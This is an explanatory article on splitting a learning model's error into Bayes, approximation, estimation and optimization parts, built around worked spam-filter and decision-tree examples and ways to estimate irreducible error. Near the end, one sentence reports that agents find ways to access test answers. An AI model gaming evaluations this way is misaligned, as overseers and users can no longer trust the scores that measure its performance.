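# Bayes, approximation and estimation error: how a model's error is decomposed and how the parts are used to diagnose failures

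## What is a model's true risk, and what is it compared with?

A trained machine learning model's error can have three sources. The Bayes error is the part no model could avoid, because the inputs do not fully determine the answer. The approximation error comes from limiting the search to one family of models, such as straight lines or neural networks of a given size. The estimation error comes from learning from a limited number of examples. This division is from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule inferred from examples will hold for new cases. Engineers use a rougher version of it to decide what to do about a model that makes too many mistakes.

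A program that detects cats in photographs might get 16% of new photographs wrong for several reasons. The photographs may be too blurred for anyone to tell, in which case the remedy is better photographs. The program may be too simple to represent what cats look like, and then it needs a richer model. Or it may have seen too few cats. The 16% figure alone doesn't show which remedy to try. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft handbook for engineers, Ng (2022) works through a case where the program also gets 15% of its training photographs wrong and the target is 5%. Ng advises that more photographs probably won't help much, since the program can't yet handle the ones it has. But a speech recogniser could have the same two error rates on recordings of which 14% are unintelligible even to people. Its 16% error on new recordings would be only two points above the best anyone could hope for,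 and little could be improved without cleaner audio.

So an error rate means little until there is something to compare it with.

### Distribution, loss and risk

The theory starts from a probability distribution, which describes how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, write it as P, a joint distribution over inputs X and labels Y, and treat the training examples as independent draws from it. They assume that P stays fixed over time and that the learner does not know it, but they assume nothing about its shape. This setup fits handwritten digits collected from many writers well, but it fits drug discovery badly because chemists choose which compounds to test, so the compounds with known labels are not a random sample.

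The input does not always determine the label. People who sort email by hand sometimes click the wrong button, and some classes overlap. In von Luxburg and Schölkopf's example, a person 1.70 metres tall might be male with probability 0.6, so anyone guessing sex from height alone will be wrong at least 40% of the time at that height.

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a spam filter's only input is whether a message has no links, one to three, or four or more.

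| Links in the message | Share of all messages | Share of these that are spam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| One to three | 30% | 70% |
| Four or more (mostly newsletters) | 20% | 40% |

That table is the whole distribution. Real email has one too, but nobody can write it down.

A loss function assigns a number to a single prediction, with larger numbers for worse predictions. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) pairs each of three common losses with a type of problem. Classification uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Predicting a quantity uses the squared loss, so a forecast of 10 newtons when the true force is 12 has a loss of 4. Predicting probabilities uses the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The log loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the event a probability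 of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The best answer depends on the loss. For a message with four or more links, the best answer under the 0-1 loss is "not spam", which is right 60% of the time. Under the squared loss, with spam coded as 1 and legitimate mail as 0, it is 0.4. Finding the classifier with the fewest training mistakes is computationally intractable in general (Nagler, 2024, *Statistical Learning Theory*), so practitioners usually train on a more convenient substitute, such as the logistic loss (a form of log loss), and then report the error rate.

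The risk of a model f, or its true risk, is its average loss over the whole distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

where ℓ is the loss and E the average over draws from P. Under the 0-1 loss this is just the error rate on new cases. Consider the rule "mark every message that has a link". It errs on the 10% of link-free messages that are spam, on the 30% of the middle group that are legitimate, and on the 60% of newsletters and the like that are legitimate. Its risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.26.

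Calculating that sum required the table. For a real filter, it would require the correct label of every message that could arrive, weighted by how often each one does, so the true risk is never observed. An engineer can choose the loss, as Nagler remarks, but the risk still depends on an unknown distribution. Anyone who knew P would not need to learn from examples, because the best classifier follows from P by a formula.

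### Choosing a model from a sample

What engineers can compute is the empirical risk, or training error: the same average, taken over the n training examples only.

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ))

A filter that mislabels 150 of 1,000 training messages has an empirical risk of 15%.

They also have to fix a set of candidate models, called the model class (textbooks often say "hypothesis class"). The class might hold every straight line, or every decision tree of a certain depth. For a neural network of fixed design, it holds every function the network can produce with some setting of its weights. The simplest principle for choosing within a class is empirical risk minimisation, which takes the member with the lowest training error. Vapnik points out that least squares is empirical risk minimisation with the squared loss, and that maximum likelihood is the same principle with the log loss.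 Most machine learning algorithms at least approximate it, though the training of a large network may stop at weights that do not minimise the training error.

Suppose now that the spam filter's model class contains only threshold rules of the form "mark any message with at least so many links". With three groups of messages there are four such rules. An engineer collects 20 messages. Ten have no links, and one of those is spam. Six have one to three links, three of them spam, and four have more, one of them spam. Set beside the true risks, the training errors look like this:

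| Rule | True risk | Error on the 20 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mark nothing | 34% | 25% |
| Mark messages with four or more links | 38% | 35% |
| Mark messages with at least one link | 26% | 35% |
| Mark everything | 66% | 75% |

The empirical risk minimiser is "mark nothing", a useless filter. This rule had the lowest training error because of a small deviation in the sample, which had three spam messages in the middle group instead of the expected four or so. Its training error is also nine percentage points below its true risk.

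Training error systematically understates the true risk of the rule it is used to choose. For a rule fixed in advance, the law of large numbers ensures that training error approaches true risk as the sample grows (Georgia Tech lecture notes, 2024). This doesn't carry over to the minimiser, because it was picked for doing well on these same examples. Suppose 1,000 classifiers answer yes or no by tossing a coin, and all are scored on the same ten examples. Each has a true risk of 50%, but there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right, and empirical risk minimisation would then choose a classifier with a perfect score. According to Vapnik, when losses are bounded, minimising training error leads reliably to the lowest risk in the class as examples accumulate if and only if the largest amount by which training error understates true risk, across all functions in the class,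 shrinks to zero.

A low training error is therefore not enough to show which model is better. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate this with measurements of the force needed to drag objects of different weights across a rough surface. A wiggly curve passes through every point, while a straight line misses most of them slightly. If either one is the true relation, the other will do badly on new objects. A physicist would bet on the line, because points do not fall almost on a line by accident, but that bet depends on more than the training error.

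### Held-out data

The usual solution is to keep some examples out of training and compute the finished model's average loss on them. Because these examples played no part in choosing the model, it can be treated as fixed in advance. Its average loss on them is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true risk, and the law of large numbers applies again. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

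A model's error rate on held-out examples is an estimate of its true risk. If the true error rate is 16%, the standard error on 1,000 held-out examples is about 1.2 percentage points, so scores from roughly 14% to 18% would be unsurprising. With 10,000 examples, the standard error falls to just under 0.4 points. The one-point gap in the cat example, between 15% on training photographs and 16% on new ones, would be too small to detect reliably with 1,000 examples. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. That is about 13 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, so a difference of three or four mistakes between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

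Practitioners usually divide their data into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, then use the validation set, which Ng calls the dev set, to compare versions and choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of a network. The test set is for the final score. It is kept separate from the validation set because someone who tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the best validation score has chosen it partly for its luck on that set. MLweb's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* requires that the test data stay out of the whole procedure, including tuning, for the estimate of the risk to be valid.

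People find it hard to avoid tuning a model to the examples used to evaluate it. In machine learning competitions, entrants see their score on a hidden set, change their model and submit again. Policy by the Numbers, a Google blog, says that scores on the public leaderboard keep improving while the models' true performance does not. Reading the examples causes the same problem faster. Ng recommends splitting a validation set of 5,000 examples into 500 that engineers study by eye, to find the kinds of mistake the model makes, and 4,500 that they only score automatically. If performance on the 500 becomes much better than on the 4,500, the team has tuned the model to the examples they studied and needs new ones.

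Held-out examples estimate a model's true risk only if they come from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on. Testing an email filter on last year's email estimates its risk on last year's email, which may differ from its risk on new email.

### Three models to compare

Held-out data give an estimate of the trained model's risk. The theory compares that risk with the risks of two other models, neither of which is available in practice.

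One point of comparison is the best possible model, also called the Bayes model. For each input, it gives the answer with the lowest expected loss, which under the 0-1 loss is the more likely label. In the toy filter example, it marks messages with one to three links and lets everything else through. Its risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.22, and no rule based on the number of links has a lower risk. This lowest attainable risk is called the Bayes risk. Under the 0-1 loss with two classes, it lies between 0, when a perfect classifier exists, and one half, when the inputs carry no information about the label and random guessing does as well as any rule.

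The best-in-class model is the member of the model class with the lowest true risk, which lies between the risks of the best possible model and the trained one. No threshold rule can mark the middle group without also marking the newsletters, so the best rule in the toy class is "mark messages with at least one link", with a true risk of 26%. The trained model is the empirical risk minimiser, "mark nothing", with a true risk of 34%. Girosi's lecture slides, *Approximation Error and Approximation Theory*, describe the three risks as how well we could possibly do, how well we can do within the class, and how well we do within the class given the data at hand. The approximation error is the increase from the best possible model's 22% to 26%, and the estimation error is the increase from 26% to 34%.

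The best possible model and the best-in-class model depend only on the distribution, the loss and the class. The trained model also depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. A different 20 messages could well have produced the 26% rule. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, add that even the training set may not determine the trained model's true risk, because two models with quite different true risks can tie for the lowest training error.

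### Where the idea comes from

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the foundations in a 1968 paper on when observed frequencies converge to true probabilities for a whole family of events at once. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, credits their books of 1974 and 1982 with separating three questions: how well the model can approximate, how well the learning principle estimates, and how hard the computation is. Brown and Ali also trace the split between approximation and estimation to the 1974 book, while Girosi credits Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, with first spelling it out clearly. The two attributions can be reconciled. By Barron's account, learning theory for neural networks had concentrated on estimation, while statisticians who fitted curves without assuming their form had long dealt with both errors together. Barron's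 contribution was to bound both errors in a single expression for a neural network, with one term that shrinks as the network gains nodes and another that grows.

A separate line of work began with *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992), which averaged squared error over many possible training sets and divided it into bias and variance. The two sets of terms soon conflicted. Geman and colleagues use "estimation error" for the total of bias and variance, while Barron puts "bias" in brackets after approximation error and "variance" after estimation error, as though the terms in each pair meant the same thing. In general they don't, and three decades later Brown and Ali were still correcting papers that equate them.

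## How is the error split into parts?

The toy spam filter that marks nothing has a true risk of 34%, and no rule based on the number of links can get below 22%. The difference, 12 percentage points, is the filter's excess risk. To divide those 12 points, put the best-in-class model between the other two. Write f_emp for the empirical risk minimiser, f_class for the best-in-class model and f_Bayes for the best possible model. Subtracting R(f_class) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged:

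R(f_emp) − R(f_Bayes) = [R(f_emp) − R(f_class)] + [R(f_class) − R(f_Bayes)]

The brackets are the estimation error and the approximation error, in that order. For the filter, 12 = 8 + 4.

Neither part can be negative. The approximation error is at least zero because no function, including f_class, has lower risk than the best possible model. The estimation error is at least zero because f_emp belongs to the model class, and f_class has the lowest risk in that class.

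The argument only requires the three risks to be finite, so it works equally well for the 0-1 loss, the squared loss and the log loss. It also doesn't require f_emp to be the empirical risk minimiser. Sutherland (2025), in the course notes *Statistical Learning Theory*, writes the same identity for any model in the class, however the learner chose it. But the estimation error is only guaranteed to be non-negative if the model is in the class. For example, a vote among several small decision trees usually isn't itself a small decision tree. Its risk can be lower than that of the best small tree, and the estimation error measured against that tree would then be negative.

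A class sometimes has no best member, because for every member there is another with lower risk. Theorists then replace the lowest risk with the infimum, the largest number that no member's risk goes below, and both parts stay non-negative.

### Fixed and varying parts

Of the three models, only the trained one depends on the sample. Bach (2020), in lecture notes on statistical learning theory, therefore calls the approximation error deterministic and the estimation error random. The filter's approximation error is 4 points whichever 20 messages the engineer collects. Its estimation error was 8 points with the sample above, but another sample could have led to any of the four threshold rules, with an estimation error of 0, 8, 12 or 40 points. Theorists often average the estimation error over all possible training sets, and a single training run can be far from that average.

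Textbooks differ on where to put the Bayes error. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) splits the whole risk instead of the excess risk, and defines the approximation error as the lowest risk in the class. By that definition the filter's approximation error is 26%, not 4%. A footnote in the book mentions the other usage. Either definition works in a proof, but the book's can mislead someone who is trying to fix a model. An approximation error of 26% suggests that a richer class would help a lot, but 22 of those points are Bayes error, which no class can remove.

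### A worked example with decision trees

Calculating the parts exactly requires a known distribution, so Rosenberg (2018), in *Excess Risk Decomposition*, a lecture at New York University, uses a made-up one. Points are spread uniformly over a unit square. Below the diagonal from bottom left to top right, a point is orange with probability 0.9 and otherwise blue. Above it, the probabilities are reversed. The best possible rule predicts orange below the diagonal and blue above it. It errs on 10% of points, so the Bayes error is 0.10.

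The model class consists of decision trees, which apply yes-or-no tests to one coordinate at a time, such as whether the horizontal coordinate exceeds 0.5. These tests divide the square into rectangles, called leaves, and the tree gives each leaf one colour. A tree that applies at most d tests to any point has depth d and up to 2^d leaves. A finite number of rectangles cannot reproduce a slanted line, so a tree can only approximate it with a staircase-shaped boundary.

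How much does the staircase cost? Where the tree agrees with the best possible rule it errs 10% of the time, and where it disagrees it errs 90% of the time. If the two disagree on a fraction A of the square, the tree's risk is

0.1 × (1 − A) + 0.9 × A = 0.1 + 0.8A.

To build a staircase with L leaves, cut the square into L/2 horizontal bands, each 2/L high. Within a band the diagonal moves sideways by 2/L. Cut the band vertically at the midpoint of that stretch and colour the left piece blue and the right piece orange. The mistakes are two right-angled triangles whose short sides are 1/L long, each with an area of 1/(2L²). The L/2 bands contain L such triangles, so A = 1/(2L) and the risk is

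0.10 + 0.4/L.

That gives 0.30 for two leaves, 0.20 for four, 0.15 for eight and 0.125 for sixteen, the values in Rosenberg's lecture.

No other tree with L leaves does better than the staircase. If the diagonal crosses a leaf over a horizontal distance w, the leaf contains a w-by-w square that the diagonal cuts in half, so giving the leaf a single colour misclassifies an area of at least w²/2. The distances for all the leaves add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when every distance is 1/L. The total error is therefore at least L × 1/(2L²) = 1/(2L), which the staircase achieves.

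The approximation error is therefore 0.4/L, which halves with each extra level of depth. The class of all straight-line boundaries has zero approximation error here because the diagonal is a straight line, so a small class that suits the problem can have a lower approximation error than a very large one that doesn't.

Rosenberg also fitted trees to samples from this distribution and measured their true risk:

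| Depth | Training examples | Lowest risk in class | Risk of fitted tree | Approximation error | Remaining excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.150 | 0.176 ± 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.125 | 0.144 ± 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 0.106 | 0.148 ± 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.102 | 0.162 ± 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 0.102 | 0.146 ± 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
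| 8 | 8,192 | 0.102 | 0.121 ± 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.019 |

(Some rows are off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

With 1,024 examples, depth 4 gives the lowest risk. The depth-8 tree has almost no approximation error, but its 256 leaves hold only four training examples each on average, so two or three unlucky labels can give a leaf the wrong colour. With 8,192 examples, the average leaf holds 32, and the depth-8 tree's risk falls to 0.121, which is below the 0.125 that is the lowest risk any depth-4 tree can reach, however much data it is trained on.

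A richer class should have a larger estimation error, but in one pair of rows the remaining excess risk falls, from 0.026 at depth 3 to 0.019 at depth 4. The fall is about as large as the measurement uncertainty, so it may be noise.

### Optimization error

Rosenberg labels the last column "estimation error plus optimization error" because the fitted tree may not minimise the empirical risk. Programs that fit trees usually choose one split at a time, without comparing all possible trees. Neural network training can also fail to reach the minimum.

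In 2007, Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, gave this shortfall its own term. If f_out is the model that training returned, then

R(f_out) − R(f_Bayes) = [R(f_out) − R(f_emp)] + [R(f_emp) − R(f_class)] + [R(f_class) − R(f_Bayes)]

where the new bracket, R(f_out) − R(f_emp), is the optimization error. Like the other two, it is a difference in true risk.

Bottou and Bousquet's point was that a learner shouldn't always try to make it small. If the luck of the sample moves the training error by a percentage point, spending another day of computing to lower it by a thousandth of a point is probably a waste. It might be better to stop the optimizer early and spend the time on more examples. So they treat learning as a problem with three choices (the model class, the number of examples to use, and a tolerance ρ for how far training error may stay above its minimum)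 and two limits (the examples available and the computing time). Each choice typically has these effects:

| | Richer class | More examples | Looser tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | falls | no effect | no effect |
| Estimation error | rises | falls | no effect |
| Optimization error | varies | varies | rises |
| Computing time | rises | rises | falls |

Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if the examples run out before the computing time does. The engineer can then run the optimizer until the optimization error is negligible, and has to balance only the approximation and estimation errors. If the time runs out first, the problem is large-scale, and the engineer has to balance all three errors. By this definition, a problem with a million examples is small-scale for someone with enough computers.

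### Which optimizer learns best?

In large-scale problems, the choice of optimizer affects both how long training takes and how well the model predicts. Bottou and Bousquet compared four methods that repeatedly adjust a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error. Gradient descent computes that direction from all n training examples before every step. Stochastic gradient descent uses one randomly chosen example per step, so each step takes little compute but is noisy. The other two methods are second-order versions of these, which also use the curvature of the error surface.

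In the table, d is the number of parameters and ε is the excess error above a multiple of the approximation error. The condition number κ is the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature near the minimum, and ν reflects the noise in single-example steps. The exponent α, between ½ and 1, describes how quickly the estimation error shrinks as the number of examples grows. The table omits constant factors.

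| Method | Cost of one step | Steps to bring training error within ρ of its minimum | Time to bring excess error down to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | nd | κ log(1/ρ) | (d²κ / ε^(1/α)) log²(1/ε) |
| Second-order gradient descent | d² + nd | log log(1/ρ) | (d² / ε^(1/α)) log(1/ε) log log(1/ε) |
| Stochastic gradient descent | d | νκ²/ρ | dνκ²/ε |
| Second-order stochastic gradient descent | d² | ν/ρ | d²ν/ε |

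The stochastic methods are the worst if judged only on optimization. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes twice as many steps with gradient descent and a hundred times as many with stochastic gradient descent.

The order reverses in the last column. Making the optimization error much smaller than the estimation error brings no gain, so Bottou and Bousquet set both to about ε. Reaching that estimation error takes roughly (d / ε^(1/α)) log(1/ε) examples, and gradient descent has to go through all of them at every step. For stochastic gradient descent, the leading term of the running time doesn't depend on n, the number of examples. If α is ½, reducing ε to a tenth of its value makes gradient descent take more than a hundred times as long, but stochastic gradient descent only ten times as long. Bottou and Bousquet conclude that stochastic methods give "the best generalization performance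 despite being the worst optimization algorithms".

The table compares guaranteed rates as problems grow large, for a fixed class of models that are linear in their parameters, with a convex and smooth loss, so it doesn't predict how a particular model will perform. It also ignores the approximation error, and Bottou and Bousquet stress that the constants d, κ and ν matter a lot in practice. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) repeats the comparison under the most favourable assumption about how fast estimation error shrinks. In computing time T, stochastic gradient descent then reaches an error proportional to 1/T, and gradient descent reaches one proportional to (log T + 1)/T. After a million units of time, gradient descent's error is about 15 times larger, before constants. Stochastic gradient descent's advantage also shrinks when the problem is badly conditioned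 (κ is large), and the method is hard to spread efficiently over many machines.

Large language models may be moving from being limited by computing to being limited by data. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), limits on computing at first kept developers from going through their training text more than once. Training collections have since grown to the scale of the accessible internet, so good data is becoming the scarcer resource, and it may no longer be right to assume that models see each text only once.

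### Why the optimization error can be negative

The model that training returns can't have a lower training error than f_emp, but it can have a lower true risk, because f_emp was chosen only for its training error. The optimization error is then negative. Suppose the engineer's search through the four filter rules had stopped early at "mark messages with at least one link". That rule has a higher training error than "mark nothing" (35% against 25%) but a lower true risk (26% against 34%), so the optimization error is −8 points. Adding the approximation error of 4 points and the estimation error of 8 points gives an excess risk of 4 points.

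The optimization error can be negative, but never by more than the estimation error. The returned model belongs to the class, so its expected error can't be lower than that of f_class, and the estimation and optimization errors can't sum to less than zero.

Engineers use this deliberately in early stopping, which means halting training when the error on validation data stops improving, even though the training error is still falling. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the benefit can be for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of the inputs. The simulated model had 2,000 weights and 1,000 noisy training examples, enough weights to classify every training example correctly. Once it does, gradient descent can always lower the training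 loss further by scaling up the weights. This makes every prediction more confident, including the wrong predictions on new cases, and the log loss has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. Wu and colleagues prove that the excess risk goes to infinity as training continues, while with a well-chosen stopping time it shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows.

The guarantee assumes that inputs follow a normal distribution and that training stops at the ideal time, which depends on the unknown true weights. In practice, the stopping time has to be chosen using a validation set.

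Repeated passes over the same data can have a similar effect. During the first pass of stochastic gradient descent each example is new, so every step is a noisy but unbiased move towards lower true risk. Later passes reuse examples, so their steps can be biased. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, study convex losses that may have sharp corners. After one pass over n examples, the excess risk is of order 1/√n, the best rate any method can guarantee in that setting. A second pass with the same step size can raise it to a level that does not shrink as n grows. They also prove that the one-pass model can have a large training error despite its near-optimal true risk. These are worst cases, with specially built losses and about as many parameters as examples or more, and practitioners often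 make several passes with good results.

Early stopping also shows that the split depends on how one describes the model class. Wu and colleagues compare early stopping with adding a penalty on large weights. At matching points, the two methods give weight vectors whose sizes differ by a factor of at most about 3.4 and whose directions are within 45 degrees of each other. So one could describe an early-stopped model as having a negative optimization error within the class of all weights. One could also describe it as close to the empirical risk minimiser of a smaller class, with weights of limited size, which has a smaller estimation error and perhaps a larger approximation error. The model and its true risk are the same under both descriptions.

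### The identity and the upper bounds

Many papers use "error decomposition" for something else: an inequality that limits the excess risk from above. It starts from an exact expansion of the estimation error, which Bach and Sutherland both use:

R(f_emp) − R(f_class) = [R(f_emp) − R_emp(f_emp)] + [R_emp(f_emp) − R_emp(f_class)] + [R_emp(f_class) − R(f_class)]

For the filter, this is 9 − 10 + 9 = 8 points. The opening 9 is the generalization gap of "mark nothing", whose training error understates its true risk by that much. It is close to the estimation error of 8 here, but it is a different quantity. (A course at the University of British Columbia used to call this gap the "approximation error", a usage Sutherland tells students to forget.)

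The bracket that compares two training errors is never positive, because f_emp has the lowest training error in the class. The estimation error is therefore at most the sum of the other two brackets, and each of those is at most the largest gap between training error and true risk for any model in the class. In the filter's class that gap is 9 points, so the estimation error is at most 18 points, and it is actually 8.

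*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of neural network theory, calls a bound of this kind a decomposition. In it, the excess risk is at most the approximation error, plus twice the largest gap (averaged over training samples), plus an optimization error. The survey measures the optimization error in training loss, so it can't be negative. For the engineer who stopped early at the better filter, it is +10 points, compared with −8 in Bottou and Bousquet's version. Applied to this one sample, the inequality gives a bound of 4 + 18 + 10 = 32 points for a filter whose excess risk is 4.

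Jiao and colleagues also give a second inequality, which doubles the approximation and optimization errors but has a statistical term that can shrink faster in favourable conditions. Theorists accept that such bounds are loose because they can often prove how fast the terms shrink without knowing the distribution, which is impossible for the exact parts of the error. But the terms of a bound don't add up to the model's actual error, so a model doesn't necessarily need more examples just because the statistical term is the largest of the three.

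## What is the irreducible part, and can it be measured?

An engineer whose spam filter gets 30% of new messages wrong needs an estimate of the Bayes error to know how many of those mistakes a better filter could avoid.

### The lowest possible error for each input

Take a single input x, and let p be the probability that its label is 1. The best rule gives the more likely label, so it errs with the smaller of the probabilities p and 1 − p. The Bayes error is the average of that smaller probability over all inputs:

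b = E[min(p, 1 − p)]

For the toy spam filter, this average is the 22% found earlier.

Other losses have their own versions. If a model predicts a quantity a under the squared loss, its expected loss at x is

E[(Y − a)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (a − E[Y | x])²

The squared term on the right is zero when the prediction equals the average outcome for that input. The conditional variance, Var(Y | x), does not depend on the prediction. For labels coded 0 and 1, it equals p(1 − p), which averages 0.156 for the filter.

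Under the log loss, a model that gives label 1 a probability of q has an expected loss at x of

H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain it is. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the irreducible part is the average entropy over inputs, which statisticians call the conditional entropy. For the filter it is 0.48 with natural logarithms.

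### Tasks with a known Bayes error

Real datasets don't include the true distribution p, so researchers who want exact Bayes errors have to construct tasks where p is known. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates several, including predicting whether a conference accepts a paper and whether a company defaults on its debts within a year.

In the peer-review task, a program draws eight qualities of a paper, such as novelty and technical validity, each at one of three levels. It adds them up with weights that depend on the type of paper, then adds a random adjustment that represents differences between reviewing committees. The adjustment is zero in 72% of cases. The conference accepts the paper if the total reaches 11.5 and the paper has no serious validity flaw. A model predicts the decision from a short memo that reports some of the qualities.

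Dai and colleagues know the probability of every combination of qualities and adjustment, so for any memo they can list the combinations that would produce it. The exact p is the share of those combinations' total probability that leads to acceptance. The credit task works the same way, with eight facts about a company's finances and a separate random adjustment.

| Task | What the memo leaves out | Bayes error | Conditional entropy (bits) |
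|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Random adjustment only | 3.4% | 0.165 |
| Peer review | Also novelty | 9.1% | 0.280 |
| Peer review | Also novelty and technical validity | 10.9% | 0.361 |
| Credit risk | Random adjustment only | 2.6% | 0.132 |
| Credit risk | Also cash buffer | 10.8% | 0.305 |
| Credit risk | Also cash buffer and principal falling due | 16.7% | 0.538 |

The Bayes error is irreducible for a given set of inputs. The same companies default in all three credit rows, and the rows differ only in what the reader knows. If a bank added the cash buffer to its memos, the lowest possible error would fall from 10.8% to 2.6%. A better model reading the original memos could not get below 10.8%.

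Bayes error comes from missing information and from chance that no listed input captures. Dai and colleagues separated the two by switching off the random adjustment. The Bayes error for peer review then fell to zero when all eight qualities were given, but only to 7.5% when novelty was left out.

The same thing happens in the toy filter if the engineer can also see whether the recipient has ever written to the sender. Among messages with four or more links, 40% are spam, and the new input might split them into equal halves that are 5% and 75% spam. The lowest possible error for the group would fall from 40% to 15%, and the filter's Bayes error from 22% to 17%. Extra inputs can't raise the Bayes error, because a rule can ignore them, but they don't always lower it under the 0-1 loss. If the new input split the link-free messages into halves that were 5% and 15% spam, the best answer would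 be "not spam" for both, and the error rate would not change. The conditional variance and entropy would still fall, since a model could now give better probabilities.

The choice of loss also affects how tasks compare. Peer review without novelty and validity has almost the same Bayes error as credit risk without the cash buffer (10.9% and 10.8%), but noticeably higher conditional entropy.

A model's expected log loss is the conditional entropy, which no model can avoid, plus the model's average divergence from the true probabilities. Dai and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities directly, on peer-review memos without novelty. After 50 example memos with their outcomes, Jev's average divergence was 0.203 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The conditional entropy was 0.280 bits, or 0.194 nats, so Jev's expected loss was about 0.40 nats, and about half of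 it was unavoidable.

A low Bayes error doesn't mean that a good classifier is useful. Only 21.1% of the simulated companies default, so a rule that always answers "no default" is wrong 21.1% of the time, not far above the best possible 16.7% in the last row of the table. For such cases, *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) works out the lowest possible balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates among positives and among negatives. For the toy filter it is 23%, and the rule that achieves it differs from the one with the lowest ordinary error. It marks messages with four or more links as spam, because 40% of them are spam, compared with 34% of all email.

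### Random label flips

Suppose that someone flips each label with probability v, regardless of the input or the label. An example that had label 1 with probability p now has it with probability

p(1 − v) + (1 − p)v = v + (1 − 2v)p

The probability of label 0 changes in the same way. As long as v is below ½, the less likely label remains the less likely one, so a Bayes error of b becomes

v + (1 − 2v)b

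With 10% of the labels flipped, a Bayes error of 2% rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 11.6%. The best rule does not change and still agrees with 98% of the original labels, but it disagrees with 11.6% of the noisy ones.

The formula converts the error rate of any fixed model. A model with a true error of 6% would have an error of 14.8% on the recorded labels, so the flips shrink its gap to the best rule from 4 points to 3.2. The formula fails if labellers mistake one class for the other more often than the reverse. The more likely recorded label can then differ from the more likely true label, in which case the best rule for the recorded labels is not the best rule for the task.

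### Human error as a reference level

In practice, engineers usually substitute a measured reference level for the Bayes error. The most common is the human error rate on the same task, as in the speech recogniser example. If people see the same input as the model, the Bayes error can't be higher than theirs, because it is the lowest error that any rule, including theirs, can achieve with that input.

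The Bayes error can be much lower than human error, and human error depends on which people are measured. In an X-ray diagnosis example from Ng's handbook, untrained people err on 15% of images, a junior doctor on 10%, an experienced doctor on 5% and a team of doctors who discuss each image on 2%. Ng would use the 2%, since the Bayes error must be at or below it.

Agreement between labellers is a worse guide to the irreducible error. Suppose 70% of people would call a message spam, and the recorded label is one person's answer. Another person picked at random will disagree with that label 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A model that always answers "spam" for this message will disagree only 30% of the time, so it can outperform the labellers without having any information they lack. Richie and colleagues (2022) showed in simulations that agreement between annotators is not an upper limit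 on a model's performance.

People may also have information that the model lacks. A doctor who examines the patient can do better than any rule that uses only the scan. The doctor's error rate may then be lower than the Bayes error for the model's inputs, and an engineer who uses that rate as the target will keep trying to improve the model when it needs more informative inputs.

### The best known model

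The lowest error rate anyone has achieved is an upper bound on the Bayes error. This estimate requires no new experiments if published results exist, but it gives no lower bound. If the best known model errs on 5% of cases, the Bayes error could be 4.9% or zero.

Dai and colleagues note that the bound also requires that the model hasn't overfitted the test set, and that this is getting harder to assume as language models train on more text and agents find ways to access test answers.

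### Nearest neighbours

A much older method uses a classifier that gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. Cover and Hart (1967) showed that, with enough data, this classifier's error rate gives both a lower and an upper bound on the Bayes error.

When examples are plentiful, the nearest one is so close to the new case that both have practically the same p. The copied label and the true label are then two independent draws, which disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Call the average of this quantity R. Because the larger of p and 1 − p is at least ½, 2p(1 − p) is never smaller than min(p, 1 − p), so R is at least b. R is also at most 2b(1 − b), because m(1 − m) is a concave function of m, the smaller probability. Solving for b gives

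(1 − √(1 − 2R))/2 ≤ b ≤ R

For the toy filter, R is 0.312, so the Bayes error must lie between 0.193 and 0.312. The true value is 0.22.

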